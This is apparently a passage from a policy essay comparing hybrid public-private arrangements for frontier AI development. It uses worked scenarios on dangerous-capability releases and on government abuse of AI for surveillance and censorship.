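Companies and governments can restrain each other. The company can refuse an improper order, and the government can stop a reckless release, an arrangement Bostrom calls a "dual veto." But they can also collude. Bostrom notes that defense contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in politically important districts.

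Finally, a hybrid is easier to adjust than a merger. A legislature can add or remove a power and observe the effects, as long as renewal doesn't become routine.

Some hybrids would still put all frontier development in a single project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. He compares it with a private project and a US national project on seven criteria. He ranks the partnership first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

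Belfield models the partnership on the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share the cost and the United States gets first access. He admits the program is notorious for delays and overspending. He also expects the US government to make the final decisions, so allies could complain or leave but not outvote it. Their threat to leave would give them some influence because they provide essential parts of the chip supply chain, though several rely on American military protection. The partnership would eventually absorb the remaining Western projects, so most of Forethought's concerns about a single project apply to it too.

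*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes that mid-sized countries build frontier models without the United States, which would create another center of power. According to the paper, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, and many of those researchers would have to leave well-paid American jobs.

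A government could also build a public model and leave private companies to compete with it. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) prefer this to the senator's plan for a 50 percent stake, though they do not completely oppose taking shares. They would raise money through taxes, such as one on data centers' energy use, and create an "AI Public Option" under democratic control. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss public model that is more transparent than the leading commercial models but much less capable. A good public model would give people an alternative if companies charged too much or behaved badly. It would not stop a private developer from releasing a dangerous model, so it would complement licensing rather than replace it.

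### When one developer finds a dangerous ability

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion discovers that its new model can break into power grids, and two rivals are about to release models with the same ability. Releasing the model now carries a 1 percent chance of an attack that does $500 billion of damage, or $5 billion on average. The developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own average loss is only $0.5 billion. A two-month delay to fix the problem would cost it $2 billion, because customers would move to its rivals. Under purely private control, it makes more money by releasing the model now.

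A state project would have no customers to lose and could quietly warn grid operators about flaws in their systems. But the state's intelligence agencies might prefer to keep the flaws secret and use them against foreign grids. If there were no independent developer at the frontier, few outsiders would have the expertise to notice the secrecy.

Under a good hybrid, the developer would have to report the discovery, independent testers would confirm it, and all three companies would have to wait. Customers would then have fewer alternatives. If that reduced the developer's cost of delay to $300 million, waiting would cost it less than its own share of the risk, so it would have little reason to fight the order. The rule would be weaker if customers could switch to a foreign model with the same ability.

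A badly designed hybrid could be worse than private control. Suppose the government tests a developer's models, but the developer doesn't have to report the dangers it finds, the military is its largest customer, and the Treasury owns a tenth of its shares. If the developer finds that a new model is dangerous, it may say nothing, and officials who learn of the danger have both a military and a financial reason to allow the release. The public might still trust the model because the government had tested it.

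### When a government abuses its powers

Suppose a president wants to use AI to identify and track political opponents. A state project would give the president a direct chain of command. Staff could resign or leak the plan, but officials could replace them, and eventually AI systems might do much of their work. If the government had only one project and its leaders were equally likely to refuse or obey, the plan would have a 50 percent chance of going ahead.

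Having several private developers would not necessarily make this abuse less likely, because the president needs only one of them to agree. If each of five developers independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3 percent of the time. After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it quickly made a deal with OpenAI, which showed how easily the government can find another supplier. However, that deal ruled out domestic mass surveillance.

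Several developers protect against censorship much better than one would. A president who wants to hide a scandal from the public needs the developer of every popular model to cooperate. If there were five, each with an independent 50 percent chance of obeying, all five would obey only about 3 percent of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because punishing one company would frighten the others. Merging the developers would still remove a protection that no oversight board could fully replace.

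Surveillance therefore needs a legal ban that applies to every supplier and to the government itself. A hybrid can provide this if companies may refuse unlawful requests and challenge threats. It fails if the same officials control contracts, permits, export licenses and government shares, because they could then make companies comply through informal pressure alone.

A government that can stop a dangerous model within a day could also stop one that embarrasses the president. An order lasting only 14 days might keep such a model blocked through an election, so a court should hear any appeal within two or three days.
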